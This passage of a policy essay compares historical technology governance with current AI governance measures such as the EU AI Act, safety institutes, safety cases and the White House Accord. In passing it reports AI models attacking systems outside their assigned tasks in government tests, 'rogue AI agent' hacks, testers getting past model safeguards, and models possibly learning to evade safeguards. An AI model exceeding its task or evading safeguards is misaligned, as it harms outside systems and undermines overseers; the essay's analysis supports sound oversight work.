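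The strict early guidelines favoured one technical path over another, as Wallsten fears an early rule will do. In September 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert wanted to copy the human insulin gene in bacteria, which the rules allowed only at the highest security level. The team flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to use its sealed rooms, but copied rat insulin by mistake. Meanwhile a young company, Genentech, had made human insulin using artificial DNA, which the rules treated more leniently. The distortion lasted only a few months because NIH could change its guidelines without asking Congress. Legislators considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. If they had passed one, relaxing the rules might have taken years.

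Recombinant DNA research was easier to govern than AI for two reasons. The main question was whether modified bacteria would survive and infect anything, and laboratories could test that on mice. Scientists also had no strong reason to get ahead by breaking the rules, since NIH could cut off their grants. But the organisers at Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was then building a huge secret weapons programme that later used the new methods. The guidelines did nothing to restrain that programme, and AI rules that exempt military projects have a similar problem.

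Asilomar's reputation also benefits from luck, because the feared danger turned out to be small. If one of the permitted experiments had started an epidemic, people would now cite the meeting as an example of scientists regulating themselves too leniently.

### Comparing the three

| | Nuclear weapons | Civil aviation | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the technology | Seven years from the first atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb | 25 years from converted bombers to four-engined airliners | Six years from the first joined DNA to human insulin | New leading models every few months |
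| Number of actors | Two dominant governments, five nuclear states by 1964 | Dozens of states and many airlines | Hundreds of laboratories, but few funders | A few leading companies, two leading states, many users |
| Ease of revision | Hard for treaties, easier for inspection rules | Easy for technical standards, hard for routes | Easy, because one agency could rewrite its own guidelines | Depends on the design |
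| Cost of an early error | Possibly nuclear war | Crashes, and an unfair share of routes | Delayed research, or a feared epidemic | From wasted effort to catastrophe |

Neither speed nor the number of actors explains whether theory or institutions came first. DNA research moved about as fast as nuclear weapons development, but the biologists still acted before they had evidence. Governments agreed on aviation safety early, even though aviation had the most actors.

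Ease of revision explains these cases better, and it was partly the designers' choice. The founders of aviation law separated technical rules, which a vote could change, from the principles in the treaty, and NIH kept its rules out of statute. Both choices kept the cost of switching low, in the terms of the previous section's worked problem. The ABM Treaty was much harder to change because both superpowers had to consent, so the case for thinking first was stronger there.

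These cases prove little about frontier AI. With three cases and four features, almost any explanation can be made to fit, and the cases are famous partly because people regard them as successes. Including other cases would shift the comparison. The ozone layer is an example that supports doing research first, since chemists explained in 1974 how certain gases could destroy it, and governments agreed in 1987 to limit those gases. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 counts against building institutions early and fixing the gaps later, because it has never had inspections and the Soviet Union violated it for about two decades.

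The IAEA and the Paris Convention show that a useful institution can be built before there is a strategic theory, and the ABM Treaty is a strong counterexample to the view that such theory is useless. But these few cases don't show how often either strategy works, or whether governments that tried one would have done better with the other.

The cases also suggest why theory mattered more for some problems than for others. Investigators can examine the wreckage of a crashed aircraft, and biologists worried about a bacterium can test it on mice. Governments couldn't run an experiment to see whether missile defences made nuclear war more likely, so they had to rely on models or guesses. Frontier AI includes both kinds of problem. A regulator can learn from an incident report whether a testing rule missed something, but it can't test how Washington and Beijing would behave if each believed the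 other was months from a decisive lead. Experience offers much less guidance on that question, so strategic research matters more.

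## What borrowed designs have done in AI governance so far

By December 2026, governments and companies had adapted at least seven existing designs to AI. None has a long record, but several have already achieved something or failed. The table lists the closest source for each and the main thing its designers changed.

| AI measure | Closest source | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European product-safety law | A separate chapter for general-purpose models |
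| National AI safety institutes | Aircraft certification | No power to stop a release |
| Safety cases | Nuclear plants and military aircraft | Must cover abilities that developers can't fully predict |
| UN scientific panel on AI | IPCC | Experts who serve as individuals, instead of a panel of governments |
| White House Accord | Financial auditing | Voluntary, with no common auditor or method |
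| Embedded evaluators | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | Companies choose to let them in |
| US-China incident channel | Cold War hotlines | Concerns AI incidents |

A borrowed design can fail because it is inadequate for governing AI (a failure of fit) or because the people responsible for an adequate design don't use it (a failure of will). Only failures of fit support doing research first, and only if strategic research, rather than engineering or more careful drafting, would have exposed the problem.

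### The EU AI Act

Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products in the same way. For a lift it works like this:

1. The law says in general terms that lifts must be safe.
2. Standards bodies write the technical detail, such as how the doors must detect a passenger.
3. The maker checks its lift against the standard. For riskier products an independent firm, called a notified body, must check it too.
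4. The maker adds the CE mark and can sell the lift anywhere in the EU. National inspectors can still test it later and order it off the market.

The third step is conformity assessment, which the AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* describes two groups of high-risk systems. One is AI in products that already need a notified body's approval. The other is AI for eight sensitive areas, such as hiring and border control, where most makers will assess their own systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives an example from the first group. Software that helps a household gas appliance burn efficiently counts as a safety component, even if its maker sells it as an energy saver, because a fault could release carbon monoxide.

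This part of the Act fits well because the software in a gas appliance has one purpose. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by its use, even though OpenAI's GPT-3, a general-purpose model with no single use, had been available for ten months. The member states and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records. The chapter regulates these models by what they can do. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, use outside testers and report serious incidents.

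The first draft didn't fit, and legislators fixed it before it became law. To do that, they only had to notice that one model could do many jobs, which didn't require a theory of competition between developers.

### Late standards

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the technical standards in the second step by April 2025, but the work was still unfinished in 2026. These bodies work by consensus in large committees and often take about three years to write a standard. AI engineers also lacked the decades of practice that lift engineers had been able to write down. They had no agreed way to measure whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly, and product standards had rarely dealt with fundamental rights.

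Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) judged that missing standards and guidance made the August 2026 deadline unrealistic for many businesses. Some member states also struggled to appoint enforcers. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, therefore postponed the deadline for the sensitive areas by 16 months, to December 2027, and for regulated products by a year, to August 2028. A member of the standards committee, writing in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, called the delay a gift to companies that use the time to prepare. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* called for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

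This happened partly because the EU borrowed a method that relies on settled engineering practice and applied it where there was little. Better measurement methods would have helped more than strategic research. The EU used a different, much faster method for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice in under ten months, finishing in July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not.

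### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine companies, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. In extreme cases it can restrict or recall a model.

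The European Commission started with the mildest of its powers under the EU AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions that the Commission sent in late August. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

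Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that all the companies had answered the safety questions, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents during testing, because its information was still incomplete. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) adds that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen said a formal investigation was a possible next step.

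The first four months produced information, some of it incomplete. In July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about incidents privately before announcing them, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But OpenAI did not file a required report on another incident in May, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

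The Office is also building research capacity while it enforces the law. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is preparing secure facilities to test models itself, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a new panel of 60 independent experts to support it. This capacity is mostly for testing models, but the Office's questions to companies also produce records useful for strategic research, such as how companies changed their practices after an incident, which an outside institute would have no legal power to demand.

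### Does product law cover testing?

In 2026, some companies' tests affected real outside systems, which challenges the assumption that testing is contained. Product law mostly begins to apply when a maker puts a product on the market, so these incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act covers unreleased models.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release. The Commission answers that the duties on an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its spokesman says it can act during testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans.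 Will they?*. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

The Commission's argument about the duties is reasonable, since the chapter on general-purpose models applies at an earlier stage than ordinary product law. But the Commission's strongest powers are still designed for products on sale. If only the developer is using a dangerous model, the Commission has nothing to recall. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin wants regulators to say which other measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

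This is the clearest case in the Act of a borrowed design fitting AI poorly, but people could have foreseen it without new strategic research. In 2023, before the law was final, Trager and colleagues had already argued for setting conditions on training.

The EU's relations with the United States are better evidence for Wallsten. The EU waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing because of American export control orders. President Trump also threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. A regulator whose main targets are foreign companies needs to know how those companies' governments will respond to a fine or a recall, and product-safety law offers little guidance on that. Strategic research might have led the EU to negotiate access to American models in advance.

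Other weaknesses come from a lack of political will. The Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei says is nowhere near enough. The Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an increase of 38 people in July. The Commission also withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier for victims of AI harm to sue, and legislators knew they were leaving this gap.

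### Safety institutes

The institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023 test AI models, but unlike an aviation authority testing a new aircraft design, they can't refuse certification. They usually depend on developers to give them access before release.

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The average model's success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from about 10 per cent in early 2024 to about 50 per cent. The institute's testers got around the safeguards of every system they examined, but for one kind of biological misuse this took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

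In September 2026 the institute reported on tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The UK government would not have these measurements if it had waited for better theory.

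The American institute had a budget of about $10 million. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary associated the old approach with "censorship". Wallsten says this completely changed the institute's mission from safety to deregulation, and the British institute "suffered a similar fate" when it became the AI Security Institute.

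Britain's AI Security Institute dropped some subjects, such as bias, but kept testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also kept testing. In 2025 OpenAI said that the center had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one working day. A year later the US president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

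For those who wanted the American institute to keep its original mission, its redirection was a failure of political will. No statute protected that mission, so a new administration could change it. The institute's founders could have learned about this risk from older agencies, without studying competition in AI. Strategic research would be more useful for predicting what companies will do if an institute gains the power to block a release, since they might then share less with it.

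### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator writes it, and a regulator looks for holes in it. British nuclear sites have used safety cases for decades. Britain extended them to offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

The pattern suits AI in one respect, because nobody has to agree in advance on a single test. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), described four arguments a developer could make:

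- the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe
- it is capable, but the controls around it would stop it
- it is capable, but it wouldn't try even without those controls
- other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training. Writing a safety case before training is harder than writing one before release, because there is no model to examine yet. It must either predict what the model will be able to do or show that the developer's controls will hold whatever abilities emerge. The second argument is weaker now that some tests have affected outside systems.

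A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious dangers. They had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe. An AI developer that has released several models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption about its next one.

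The obvious remedy is to have independent engineers with time to challenge the safety case's argument, and the Nimrod inquiry is a better guide to that than a model of an AI race. But a race model helps in deciding what happens when a safety case isn't good enough. A developer that would have to stop training while its rivals continued has a strong reason to write a convincing case, whatever the evidence shows.

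### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without prescribing policy. In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, who serve as individuals. The United States voted against. The panel is supposed to write a summary report every year, and the first was due in time for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

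Wallsten objects that the panel can only synthesise research that others have done. He points out that the IPCC never produced original climate science, and that without foundational strategic research on AI governance "there is nothing to synthesize". He regards his proposed institution and the panel as complements, since the panel would assess the research that the institution produced.

He is right about the division of labour. The panel's remit also excludes military uses of AI, so it would struggle to cover much of the rivalry between governments even if the research existed. That makes it a poor fit for anyone who wants it to explain how states will behave, and supports the case for more strategic research. But the panel was never meant to do that job, so this isn't a flaw in its design. It also has plenty to synthesise about AI's abilities, AI's effects on jobs and the reliability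 of tests.

Wallsten also underrates how much a synthesis can encourage new research. In 2015 governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5 degrees of warming, a level that few studies had examined closely. Climate scientists knew the report was coming and quickly produced many new studies, which the IPCC assessed in 2018. A UN panel that listed the unanswered questions about AI competition could have a similar effect if someone paid researchers to answer them.

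### Evidence on voluntary commitments

The best numbers on voluntary commitments come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

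| Company or group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| First seven to sign | 69% |
| Next eight to sign | 45% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results, but the higher figure is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, at 92 per cent, partly because firms that made neither got credit automatically. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps to promote the models.

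These scores measure what companies disclose. A company with excellent security could score zero because it kept its methods secret. The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. The early signers may have scored higher because they already worked this way.

The findings still point to weaknesses in the design. The commitments were vague, they treated companies with different businesses alike, and nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept them. Anyone familiar with contracts could have predicted that these faults would cause trouble. The drafters could have corrected them without strategic research, if the companies had been willing to sign something stricter.

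Wallsten could reply that willingness is itself strategic, because what a company will sign depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it cited competitive pressure when it dropped its flat promise on safeguards in February 2026. A unilateral promise that a company drops when rivals catch up is arguably a failure of fit. But Anthropic made the promise even though the simple model of a race between two developers, published in 2013, had already implied that a safety rule for the leader alone would be unstable.

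### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and stop them from entering other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
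3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

American companies already use a similar structure for their accounts. Congress strengthened it in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the company's accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. Congress limited the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients, required independent audit committees, made executives personally certify the accounts, and created a body to inspect the auditors.

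The Accord borrows the internal checks, the outside auditor and the board committee, but leaves out the legal penalties and the inspection of auditors. It also sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one auditor's approval may mean much less than another's. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

By December the main result was a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The 2023 commitments lacked such dates, which make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise. It is too early to judge whether the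 controls work.

If the Accord fails because a company hires a friendly auditor, the cause will mainly be a lack of will. Enron had shown the danger, and Trump chose a voluntary agreement that he called morally binding. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

### Embedded evaluators

The Accord's auditors could visit once a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

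American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. The inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down, and they can inspect the plant without notice. The commission limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect. An evaluator invited by an AI company has none of these protections unless the contract provides them, and the company could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

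Even a weak version could be useful, because an on-site evaluator might see a company cut a safety test short after a rival's release. Strategic researchers outside the companies can rarely observe that directly. They would learn more if evaluators could publish what they saw, perhaps after a delay to protect commercial secrets.

### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Axios reported the announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange no later than November.

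The pattern comes from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a hotline. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Both governments wanted to avoid an unintended war, and a message could help prevent one even if they trusted each other very little.

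A communication channel can fail simply because one side won't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from the American defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart, and better research on AI competition wouldn't have changed that.

The two governments also have to decide what to report, and strategic research could help most with that decision. A warning that an AI model is attacking computers in both countries could prevent one government from blaming the other. But it would also reveal something about what the sender's models can do, and in the race models examined earlier, such information can make close rivals take more risks. Soviet and American officials could report a missile accident without revealing much about how far ahead they were, because each side already knew roughly what the other's missiles could do.

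## Ways to act while keeping later choices open

A government can take steps that are easy to reverse, or that make later steps easier, without adopting a lasting design or waiting for research. In terms of the earlier worked problem, such steps keep switching easy. The proposals below all take this approach, but some require much more knowledge of rival developers and governments than others.

### Radical optionality

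Winter and Bullock want governments to hold back on restrictive rules for frontier AI and meanwhile to spend heavily on the ability to write and enforce good ones. They call this radical optionality, and they base it on four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI might change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm or good will come of them, or how best to manage them.
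3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology arrives.

Holding back means that governments would not ban AI research or make developers prove that a system is safe before they build it. Governments would instead:

- require developers to report test results and security measures to an agency in confidence, and to publish what isn't sensitive
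- protect employees who tell the government about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law
- test frontier models, and support independent testers as well
- write security standards that make models harder to steal, and make some government contracts depend on meeting them
- hire more technical experts than today's work requires, perhaps with a reserve of outside experts for emergencies

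The burden on companies would be light. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule, and Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months.

Winter and Bullock argue that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing could be worth its cost if AI turns out to be as important as they assume. Like Wallsten's $12 million argument, this reasoning is weak because it could justify government spending on almost any project. But the sums involved are modest. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who heads public policy at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates that a fully capable American testing centre would cost about $84 million a year.

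All this would build regulatory capacity, which is different from the strategic research capacity Wallsten wants. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, discuss the daily work of a well-funded agency, which would include evaluating models, setting standards and writing security requirements for government suppliers. None of this work would show how rivals would respond to a rule.

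Part of the case against restrictive rules depends on how much authoritarian states would gain if democracies restricted AI, which is a question for strategic research. Winter and Bullock doubt that such restrictions would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would almost certainly carry on.

A government can begin most of these measures even if it knows little about its rivals. Publication is the exception, because in some of the race models a developer that learns how close its rival is cuts its safety work. Confidential reports mostly avoid this problem.

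Officials may be tempted to misuse new powers. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the American government used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. But they argue that collecting information and testing models give officials little power to punish anyone, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies.

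That reply is reasonable for reporting and testing, but it assumes that the agencies stay competent. A reader of Bullock's later article on the subject pointed out that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 lets the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Experts may be reluctant to join an agency whose leaders can lose their jobs for political reasons.

It is also unclear when a government should stop preparing and start regulating, and the option to regulate later is worth little if nobody can agree to use it. Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become so advanced that regulating it is a national security imperative.

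The if-then rule, one of the flexible tools Winter and Bullock recommend, is a partial answer. A legislature passes such a rule now, but it takes effect only after a specified event. For example, a law could require much stronger security for any model that government testers find can shut down a power grid without human help. Legislators could debate the trigger before any company was close to it. But a developer approaching the trigger would have a reason to avoid testing, so the rule would work only if testing were compulsory.

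If-then rules would also reduce the risk that light rules delay stronger ones until the industry is strong enough to block them, as Callander fears. A conditional rule passed early would already be law by then. Companies could still try to repeal it, but that is usually harder than stopping a bill. Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption covers the time it takes to hire staff and set up institutions, but not the risk of losing the political opportunity to pass stronger rules.

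### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, starts from the observation that governments in a crisis tend to use mechanisms they already have. It therefore recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which would work like this:

1. Before any crisis, states agree on a draft's scope, its main obligations and, in general terms, how they would enforce it.
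2. They write it in modules, so that they can later use the parts that suit the crisis. An AI-designed germ and an AI-driven market crash would need different ones.
3. They leave the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up, until the time comes to approve the agreement.
4. When a crisis makes agreement possible, they adjust the draft, sign it and rely as far as possible on existing bodies to enforce it.

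Chatham House also wants governments to prepare domestic emergency powers, such as the power to demand data quickly or restrict a system temporarily. These powers would take effect when a defined trigger is met, and courts would limit their use.

Its example of a ready-made draft concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do little harm to the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. According to Chatham House, an American-led draft for phasing them down was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and it sped up the agreement.

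The example shows that a draft can stay useful through a long wait, but no sudden crisis produced the agreement in Kigali. The negotiators were also amending the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on the ozone layer that nearly every country had already joined and that had its own fund and regular meetings. Frontier AI has no comparable treaty to amend.

The Chernobyl accident is a closer match. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines for reporting accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had used the guidelines to write a binding convention on early notification. They too had an established agency to work through, which suggests that a draft is most useful when an institution already exists to carry it out.

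Dafoe's doubt about detailed blueprints applies to these drafts, and Watney gives a technical example of how quickly they could become outdated. Two or three years before he wrote in 2026, most people in AI safety thought developers should train their models on alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The emerging view is that developers should leave this research out of the training data, because models could learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. A treaty drafted in 2023 might have required a harmful practice.

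Watney still wants well-vetted proposals ready in advance, because major laws often come in bursts. Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had created NASA and a defence research agency, and had passed a law to fund education. Legislators who have no good proposal at such a moment may pass a symbolic law, or one the industry wrote.

Drafters can make a draft less likely to go out of date by putting technical requirements in annexes that are easy to replace. The main text could cover matters that change more slowly, such as who calls the first meeting, how soon a government must report an incident and who may see the report. This wouldn't protect the draft from political change, so drafters also need to keep checking what rival governments would accept.

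### Rules that expire or adjust

Legislators can also make a law easier to revise. A sunset clause ends the law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A review date requires someone to reconsider the law, but it stays in force unless legislators change it. An adjustable threshold lets an agency change a number, such as the computing power above which a model counts as frontier, without a new law.

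Revision worked well for the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. Expert panels then reported regularly on the science and on possible substitutes. Members could vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covered, and the new limits bound every member without a new treaty to ratify. In 1990 they decided to phase out the main gases by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

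Revision worked much less well for the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made fourteen permanent and set a new expiry date for one that let investigators demand business records. A secret court then allowed the government to use that provision to collect the phone records of nearly all Americans. Congress renewed the provision in 2010 and 2011, and many members voted without knowing about the programme. Edward Snowden's leaks made the programme public in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection at the provision's next expiry date, in 2015.

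A review date for an AI law would achieve little if developers kept the relevant facts secret, so it works best together with the reporting duties that Winter and Bullock recommend. The Montreal Protocol's members knew how its rules were working, and some chemical companies also stood to profit from selling substitutes. Most members of Congress could not judge the Patriot Act until someone leaked the information they needed.

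A rule with a sunset clause expires if the legislature can't agree to renew it, while a rule with only a review date stays in force. If Callander is right that the AI industry will grow stronger, companies could get rid of a rule that has a sunset clause just by blocking the vote to renew it. A review date would prevent this, but it would also leave any mistakes in the rule in place until the legislature agreed to fix them.

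An agency can change an adjustable threshold without a new vote in the legislature, but a bill that includes one may be harder to pass. Earlier versions of California's SB 1047 had a definition of covered models that was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed $100 million figure to assure start-ups that the law wouldn't affect them. An adjustable number couldn't have given them the same assurance, because an agency might later lower it. Winter and Bullock would accept this drawback and have politicians supervise the agency.

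Drafters also have to guess which parts of a rule will need changing. The EU AI Act lets officials update many of its details, but its main definitions are fixed. Some of its duties apply to models rather than to the companies that make them, and it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* warns more generally that many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to new uses of AI, its effects on international law, and political change among the bodies that govern it. An agency can adjust a threshold to keep up with technical progress, but that won't help if the members of an agreement stop trusting one another.

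### Several linked bodies

Another way to keep choices open is to divide AI governance among several bodies, so that governments can change one without rebuilding the rest. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick make this case in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A regime complex is a set of overlapping international arrangements in which no body has authority over the others. The one for climate policy consists of several treaties, the IPCC, various funds, the World Bank and networks of cities.

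Klein and Patrick see three advantages for AI:

- governments can work on several problems at once, such as scientific assessment and military use
- each body can have the members that suit its task
- work can begin with voluntary agreements, without waiting for a treaty

A small group of countries can also start an institution that others join later. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its members later extended its work to terrorist financing and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council also accepted its standards.

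For each task, founders of such bodies need to know which governments have enough in common to cooperate and whether those left out could undermine the work, but they don't need a complete theory of AI competition.

Klein and Patrick acknowledge that, with nobody in charge, the bodies may duplicate some work and leave other work undone. They also acknowledge that a government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another or found a rival, which is known as forum shopping. They see cyberspace governance as a warning of how far this fragmentation can go.

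People also disagree about whether a single body would govern AI better than a network would. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* favours widening the existing network over consolidating it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) concludes that many of the trade-offs depend on how well people design the central body.

Wallsten calls a regime complex "incomplete, not wrong". He thinks several bodies can coordinate only if they share a vocabulary and evidence about which measures work. He notes that people use "AI safety" for at least four things: research on making AI systems pursue their intended goals, tests for dangerous abilities, engineering that makes products reliable, and the design of institutions to govern frontier development. If one body counts chatbots that give bomb-making instructions as safety incidents and another counts faulty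 medical diagnoses, their totals couldn't be meaningfully combined.

He is right that this would cause trouble, and Klein and Patrick partly agree, since they want countries to negotiate shared principles from the start. But committees can agree on definitions without a new theory of competition, as climate negotiators did when they settled how to count emissions from different gases. Shared terms also wouldn't remove conflicts of interest. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit. By Wallsten's account, Britain thought it did too little on governance and security, while the United States thought it went too far towards regulation. They seem to have understood the text but wanted different things from it.

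A regime complex needs strategic research mainly to deal with forum shopping. A testing body with strict rules could lose members to a laxer rival, so its founders would want to know what would keep members from leaving.

### Choosing without knowing the odds

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a set of methods for cases in which people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on how the system works. By contrast, a farmer who knows that hail falls one year in ten can work out whether insurance is worth buying. Under deep uncertainty, analysts look for a measure that does tolerably well in many futures, instead of trying to pick the most likely one, and then look for the circumstances in which that measure would fail.

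London's long-term flood plan keeps later choices open by setting out different sequences of works for different rates of sea-level rise. Engineers track the rate so that they know when to switch to another sequence.

One simple method is to compare the designs' regrets. A design's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result any available design would have achieved there. Suppose a government is choosing between two designs. Under licensing, developers need permission before each large training run. Under reporting and testing, they must share information and let officials test their models, but they don't need permission. The numbers in this example are invented, and higher is better.

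| Design | Slow progress | Fast progress, rivals adopt the same rule | Fast progress, rivals exploit the rule | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 2 (regret 2) | 10 (regret 0) | −6 (regret 8) | 8 |
| Reporting and testing | 4 (regret 0) | 5 (regret 5) | 2 (regret 0) | 5 |

Licensing is much better than reporting and testing if AI advances quickly and rival countries also license their developers, but it does real harm if those countries race ahead instead. Reporting and testing never leads to disaster, and its largest regret is smaller, so a government that wanted to limit its regret would choose it. It is also the only option for a government that won't accept any result below zero.

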